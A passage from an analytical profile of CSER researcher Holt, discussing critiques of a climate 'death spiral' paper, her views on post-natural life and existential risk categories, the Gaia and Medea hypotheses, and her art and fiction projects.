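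Baum (2024) made the opposite criticism in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that Beard, Holt and colleagues had set too strict a test. They had written that a change poses a credible risk of global catastrophe only if it is too deep for any adaptation, too fast for people to keep up with, too complex for them to coordinate a response, or able to counteract their efforts. Baum objected that under the first three conditions, even a tiny chance of adapting would be enough to dismiss a risk. Even 20°C of warming, which could plausibly destroy civilisation, might fail the test because some people could perhaps survive on high ground or in air-conditioned domes.

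One can read the conditions more generously, so that a risk counts if there is a reasonable chance that adaptation would be impossible. But the authors didn't put it that way, and Baum's version is clearer. In his version, a danger belongs on the list until research shows that it could not pass the threshold for catastrophe. The death spiral relies on the fourth condition, which Baum called ambiguous.

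Baum also disputed the comparison with nuclear winter. Sagan's article relied on a simple model with cooling of up to 35°C, while later models gave about 10°C, and its claims about agriculture rested on private communication with two people. Baum considered severe heat at least as clear a mechanism for catastrophe. He agreed that moderate warming might need a complicated chain of events to cause one, and credited the 2021 paper with describing several such chains. The forum critics and Baum disagreed about how worried to be, but both were uncertain about the steps between a damaged climate and a failing society.

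### Later use of the idea

Catherine Richards, whose work the author had recommended on the forum, addressed those steps more systematically. Richards and colleagues (2024) drew on 41 studies to map the evidence connecting climate change, food insecurity and societal collapse in a diagram of causes and effects. Researchers had mostly used statistics to study whether food insecurity leads to conflict, but interviews and surveys to study whether it leads to migration or death. The diagram helps show which links have support, though it doesn't measure how strongly one failure drives the next.

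*Climate Endgame* continued the same line of thought with Kemp as lead author and without Holt. Kemp and colleagues called for research into how climate damage could cascade through fragile societies, and they counted people's responses as a fourth component of risk alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might reduce average harm, but temperatures would rise sharply if a war stopped the spraying. The article's main reference list omits the 2021 paper, so the shared author is better evidence of a connection than any citation.

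Beard and Kemp (2024), who had both co-written the 2021 paper, cited it for the phrase "global systems death spirals" in a chapter of *Existential Change* and gave inequality a larger role. They argued that 3°C of warming could be entirely manageable in a world with high cooperation, equality and trust, but catastrophic in one with severe inequality, polarisation and conflict. This is a useful correction to forecasts that attach disaster to a particular temperature. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any outcome at 3°C would be consistent with it unless someone specifies in advance how much inequality or distrust is too much.

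The most general version so far is *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025), which Beard and Kemp co-authored but Holt did not. It cites the 2021 paper to support the view that the worst effects of climate change will probably come indirectly, through conflict, famine and mass displacement. Its framework covers far more than climate, and adds the concepts of amplification, where a system makes the damage from a hazard much larger, and latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change.

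They illustrated the trade-off in connected systems with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all fall. Trade in food similarly covers local shortages but can also spread large ones, and governments that respond by restricting trade usually push prices up further. One remedy is to divide vital systems into modules so that a failure stays contained. Arnscheidt and colleagues cited another 2021 paper, by Asaf Tzachor, Richards and Holt, as an example of this approach.

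## Essays, art and her own views on nature and technology

Holt co-wrote most of her academic work on risk, so her own opinions are easier to find in an essay and an interview. The essay, *Why the 'post-natural' age could be strange and beautiful*, appeared on the BBC Future website in May 2019. Post-natural organisms are those that people have deliberately altered in ways that can be inherited. A dachshund is post-natural because breeders chose its short legs and its puppies inherit them, but a pruned tree is not, because its seedlings don't inherit the pruning.

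In the extract that CSER published, Holt began by saying that people have always influenced the planet's plants and animals. She then asked how nature would change if humanity flourished far into the future, and how genetic manipulation might affect human biology and evolution. Her short answer was that the result would be "strange, potentially beautiful and like nothing we're used to".

The Center for PostNatural History's *What is PostNatural History?* rejects the idea that genetic engineering is just the latest stage of a long history of human influence on nature. It points out that no amount of selective breeding will put an orb spider's silk genes into a goat's mammary gland, and that nobody could own a genetic sequence before. Both points are compatible with Holt's opening, which starts with that long history. People have always altered other species, but breeders were limited to the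 variation they found in animals that could mate with one another, and engineers are not. Thousands of years of mostly harmless breeding are therefore weak evidence that engineered organisms will be harmless too. The gene drives in the horizon scan that Holt joined later in 2019 are a good example, because they can spread through a wild population in a way that no dog breed does.

In her 2021 interview with CSER, Holt extended the question to whole ecosystems. She said that artificial ecologies and edited genomes challenge the idea that living things organise themselves, from individual beings and large animal colonies up to the biosphere. The order in a hover wasp nest, for example, comes from what each female does, without a plan. If a designer chose the species in a forest and edited their genes, some of the forest's order would come from the design, and that order might not last once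 the designer stopped managing the forest.

### Extinction, transformation and the futures between

Holt's interest in altered humans also affects what she counts as an existential risk. She told CSER that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had led the field with four categories, which he first called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden disaster that ends intelligent life that originated on Earth. In a crunch, people survive but permanently lose the chance to become posthuman, or develop abilities far beyond those of people today. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything of value.

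Three of Bostrom's four categories refer to posthumanity, and a crunch is a disaster because people never reach it. Holt's scheme nearly reverses this. Her category of extinction is much like a bang, but her extreme example of radical transformation is humanity willingly directing its own evolution from a carbon-based form to a silicon-based one. If everyone made that change and the new beings flourished, it would count as a success in Bostrom's scheme, or at least not as a failure, while Holt's scheme would list it alongside extinction.

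The disagreement is about values, so no forecast can settle it. Someone who welcomes the change could say that beings with our memories, attachments and ideals would be our successors in every way that matters. A person who fears it could answer that the change might be irreversible, and that if the silicon beings turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Holt did not say which of these considerations influenced her, or whether it matters that people would have chosen the change.

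Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argued more broadly that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, under transhumanist and other ethical assumptions that most people do not share. Holt's categories do not depend on the assumption that humanity ought to become posthuman, but they need some other standard for telling a catastrophe from a mere change. Our descendants in a million years would probably be a different species even without technology, and few people would call that a risk.

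The need for a standard is clearest in Holt's intermediate category, since she said such a changed way of living could be "either good or bad or just new". She suggested several novels about such futures, including Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a state keeps its citizens contented and unfree, and his *Island*, about a society he meant as an ideal. Both societies are very unlike ours, but only the one in *Brave New World* is an obvious candidate for a list of risks.

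Holt named two futures she would consider bad enough to be existential. In one, human freedom is drastically and permanently curtailed. This fits the usual definition well, because humanity would lose much of what it could have become. In the other, people achieve complete material independence from nature, possibly with the extinction of everything else.

The second case is harder because only one of Holt's two reasons for preserving nature applies to it. She argued that nature should be preserved for its own sake and because human flourishing is "wholly dependent" on healthy ecosystems, but the second reason does not apply to a future where people no longer need ecosystems. Her objection must rest on the value of other living things in themselves, or on the idea that people cut off from them would lose something no technology could replace. Both positions are respectable, but a reader who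 values nature only for its usefulness has no reason to accept either. Her view also fits the optimism of the BBC essay, since a world of strange new organisms would still be full of life.

Holt then said that capitalism "in its current form" is an existential threat in several domains and deserves particular concern. She gave no argument for this in the interview and didn't say which domains she meant, how the harm would come about or what should replace the present system. It is unclear whether by "existential" she meant extinction or one of her wider categories, such as a lasting loss of freedom.

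Two of Holt's joint papers describe companies that could profit while other people bore the risk: fossil fuel companies in the 2021 climate paper and pesticide makers in the horizon scan. These examples support a claim about badly regulated markets, and the phrase "in its current form" suggests that Holt may have meant no more than this.

The stronger claim, that capitalism is the main source of the danger, faces difficult counterexamples. Governments built nuclear arsenals for military reasons, and Soviet planners drained much of the Aral Sea to grow cotton. Both cases suggest that rivalry and unaccountable power can produce disasters without private profit. Defending the stronger claim would require showing that capitalism makes such disasters more likely than realistic alternatives would, which Holt did not attempt.

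### Gaia and Medea

Holt also told CSER about two large ideas that she thought could motivate people to act on climate change and biodiversity loss. The first is the Gaia hypothesis, which the scientists James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) defines Gaia as the system of all life and the non-living processes it interacts with. The hypothesis is that this system's behaviour, such as regulating temperature, is generally good for life.

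Lovelock illustrated the idea with Daisyworld, a computer model he built with Andrew Watson. It simulates an imaginary planet with dark and pale daisies and a sun that slowly gets brighter. While the planet is cold, dark daisies do better because they absorb more heat, and their spread warms the planet. Later, when the sun is stronger, pale daisies do better because they reflect heat, and their spread cools the planet. The temperature stays within a range that suits daisies even though no daisy acts for the common good.

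Biologists objected that real life had no reason to evolve this way. Natural selection normally needs a population whose members differ and reproduce, so that those with useful features leave more offspring. Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, summarise the objection that Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection because it does not belong to a population of Gaias and does not reproduce. Multi-level selection, which drew Holt to the subject, can act on wasp nests because they compete with one another, but it seems not to work at the level of the planet.

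The biologist W. Ford Doolittle, an early critic, later recalled that Lovelock's book had "both delighted and infuriated" him. The *New York Review of Books* turned down his hostile review, but he published it in 1981 with help from Margulis, who wrote a reply.

Doolittle has since become much more sympathetic. He answers the objection by arguing that persistence can partly substitute for reproduction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 planets with life, half have a feature that steadies the climate. Every billion years, 10 per cent of the steadier biospheres die out, as do half of the others. After four billion years, about 328 of the steadier biospheres and 31 of the others are left. The share with the steadying feature has risen from 50 to about 91 per cent, although no biosphere has reproduced.

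This explains why survivors tend to be stable, but not how the stabilising features arose. Doolittle proposes that these features evolve at lower levels for other reasons. Microbes, for example, readily exchange genes, probably because viruses and other carriers of genes benefit from being passed around. As a side effect, populations of microbes can adapt quickly when conditions change, which keeps nutrients cycling. The longer a biosphere lasts, the more of these helpful side effects it can accumulate.

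The philosopher Samir Okasha considered selection without reproduction uninteresting. He pointed out that buildings also differ in their chances of demolition, but that does not make them adapt. Doolittle replied that a biosphere keeps evolving while it persists, so the oldest ones are likely to have become harder to destroy. A building becomes harder to destroy only if somebody improves it. A team including Wilkinson, Williams and Lenton found support for Doolittle's idea in a simple quantitative model.

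We have only one inhabited planet to examine, however, and observers could exist only on a planet where life had survived. We would therefore see a long history of life on Earth whether the planet had effective regulation or extraordinary luck. A related idea, sequential selection, suits a single planet better. When life destabilises its surroundings, that arrangement of life and environment soon collapses and a new one forms, until one lasts.

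Arthur and Wilkinson, who support the Gaia hypothesis, think persistence is important but see no need to call it Darwinian. They think a theory of the whole planet has to be consistent with natural selection but need not be derived from it, just as forecasters don't derive the weather from quantum mechanics. They also criticise Doolittle for saying little about the environment and for neglecting computer models. Doolittle had complained that the regulation in Daisyworld was "baked in". Arthur and Wilkinson answer that in a later model, which gives microbes simple rules for reproducing and mutating, nutrient recycling emerges without anyone programming it. This is a good reply to the charge that regulation is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show how well the real Earth regulates itself.

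Holt described Gaia theory as seeing the biosphere partly as the largest unit of selection, which is the most disputed version of the idea. The definition Arthur and Wilkinson use requires only that the whole system behaves in ways that are good for life, so someone can accept it without believing that selection ever acted on the planet as a unit.

The other idea, which Holt called Gaia's "dark mirror", is the Medea hypothesis. The palaeontologist Peter Ward named it after the woman in Greek myth who killed her own children. Ward told the University of Washington, where he worked, that life was already making the Earth uninhabitable, because it "keeps evolving, and there are unintended, often negative, consequences". A commonly cited example is the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes that released the gas probably poisoned many others. The oxygen also reacted with methane,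 a greenhouse gas that had kept the planet warm, and may have caused a long ice age.

In his talk *The Medea Hypothesis*, Ward said that life had caused all but one of the mass extinctions. Turney (2009), who reviewed Ward's book of the same name for *Times Higher Education*, was not convinced.

Holt cited two pieces of evidence for the hypothesis: the many mass extinctions in the past, and the rarity of life in the universe. The extinctions are relevant only where living things caused them, and whether they did is disputed. The rarity of life is even weaker evidence, because nobody knows how rare life is, and if it is rare, the reason could be that it seldom begins. Life has also continued on Earth for billions of years, so if it tends to destroy itself, it has not yet done so completely.

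Gaia and Medea are less opposed than they sound. Under sequential selection, a planet goes through unstable arrangements that collapse before it reaches a stable one, so its history can include both disasters that life brought on itself and long periods of regulation.

The ideas matter to Holt mainly as stories. She said they are grounded in science but also appeal to people's liking for storytelling. Arthur and Wilkinson similarly hope that Gaia can capture the public's imagination in ways that "respectable but dour" earth science has not. This is plausible, but neither Holt nor Arthur and Wilkinson offered evidence that hearing these stories changes what people do. The stories could even backfire if Gaia reassures people that the planet will repair itself or Medea persuades them that decline is inevitable.

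### A recording, a grant, a novel and some pictures

Holt tried a cultural approach with Bram Thomas Arnold, whom the University of Reading describes as an artist who started with walking and moved into performance, drawing and broadcasting. They contributed research to the Dasgupta Review, a study of the economics of biodiversity published in February 2021, which the British Treasury had commissioned from the economist Partha Dasgupta. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, Dasgupta also chaired CSER's management board, which may explain how Holt, a zoologist at CSER, and Arnold became involved.

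They held a remote audio workshop and asked philosophers, theologians and other thinkers about the value of biodiversity apart from its usefulness or price. An economist can estimate a wetland's worth from the cost of building walls to prevent the same floods, but this leaves out any value the wetland has in itself. Critics of the review later argued that treating biodiversity loss as an asset management problem avoided questioning economic growth, so there was reason to ask about other kinds of value.

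The workshop produced *Sunlight, but dreaming*, an audio artwork that Arnold and Holt (2021) released through CSER on 16 March. Holt told CSER that one of the strongest themes in the responses was that culture is an underused means of bringing about change. People who agree to discuss the non-economic value of nature for an art project are likely to hold this view already, so the theme is better treated as a starting point for further work than as evidence that culture changes behaviour.

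Holt continued this theme in her two-year project with the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation. She wanted to help develop a new ecological narrative for a coming period of instability and possible breakdown. The project suited the foundation's interests. *What We Fund* lists the foundation's overall themes as unsustainable consumption and its effects on natural systems, and says that the foundation has recently supported tools for understanding how social and natural systems reach irreversible tipping points together.

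It is unclear what the grant produced. CSER's later profile of Holt doesn't identify a finished narrative, and the only artwork it lists, *Sunlight, but dreaming*, came out of the earlier research for the Dasgupta Review.

Her novel is also hard to assess. In 2021 CSER said she was working on speculative fiction about existential risk, and the profile archived in February 2025 still described the book as in progress. Fiction suits her intermediate category because a novelist can show an ordinary day in a future that a risk assessment would cover in a line. Holt said speculative fiction was one of the ways she became interested in existential risk.

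Her collaboration with the artist and book designer Phyllida Bluemel was more directly about her research. According to Falmouth University's page *Phyllida Bluemel*, the two worked on "translating the outcomes" of Holt's fellowship at CSER. Bluemel lectures in illustration at Falmouth and has an undergraduate degree in philosophy from Cambridge.

Two pictures that are probably theirs appeared in *Physics Today* in August 2026. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, credits them to an unnamed illustrator and an unnamed CSER researcher. One shows how defence technologies can be used for both protection and surveillance, and the other shows how people both respond to hazards and create them. The second is close to the argument of the 2021 climate paper, which treated people's responses as part of the danger.

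Neither CSER nor Holt's collaborators report measuring the effect of the recording or the pictures. They could have done so fairly cheaply, for example by playing *Sunlight, but dreaming* to a random half of a group of volunteers, giving the other half a written summary of the same ideas, and asking everyone a month later what they remembered and whether they had acted on it.
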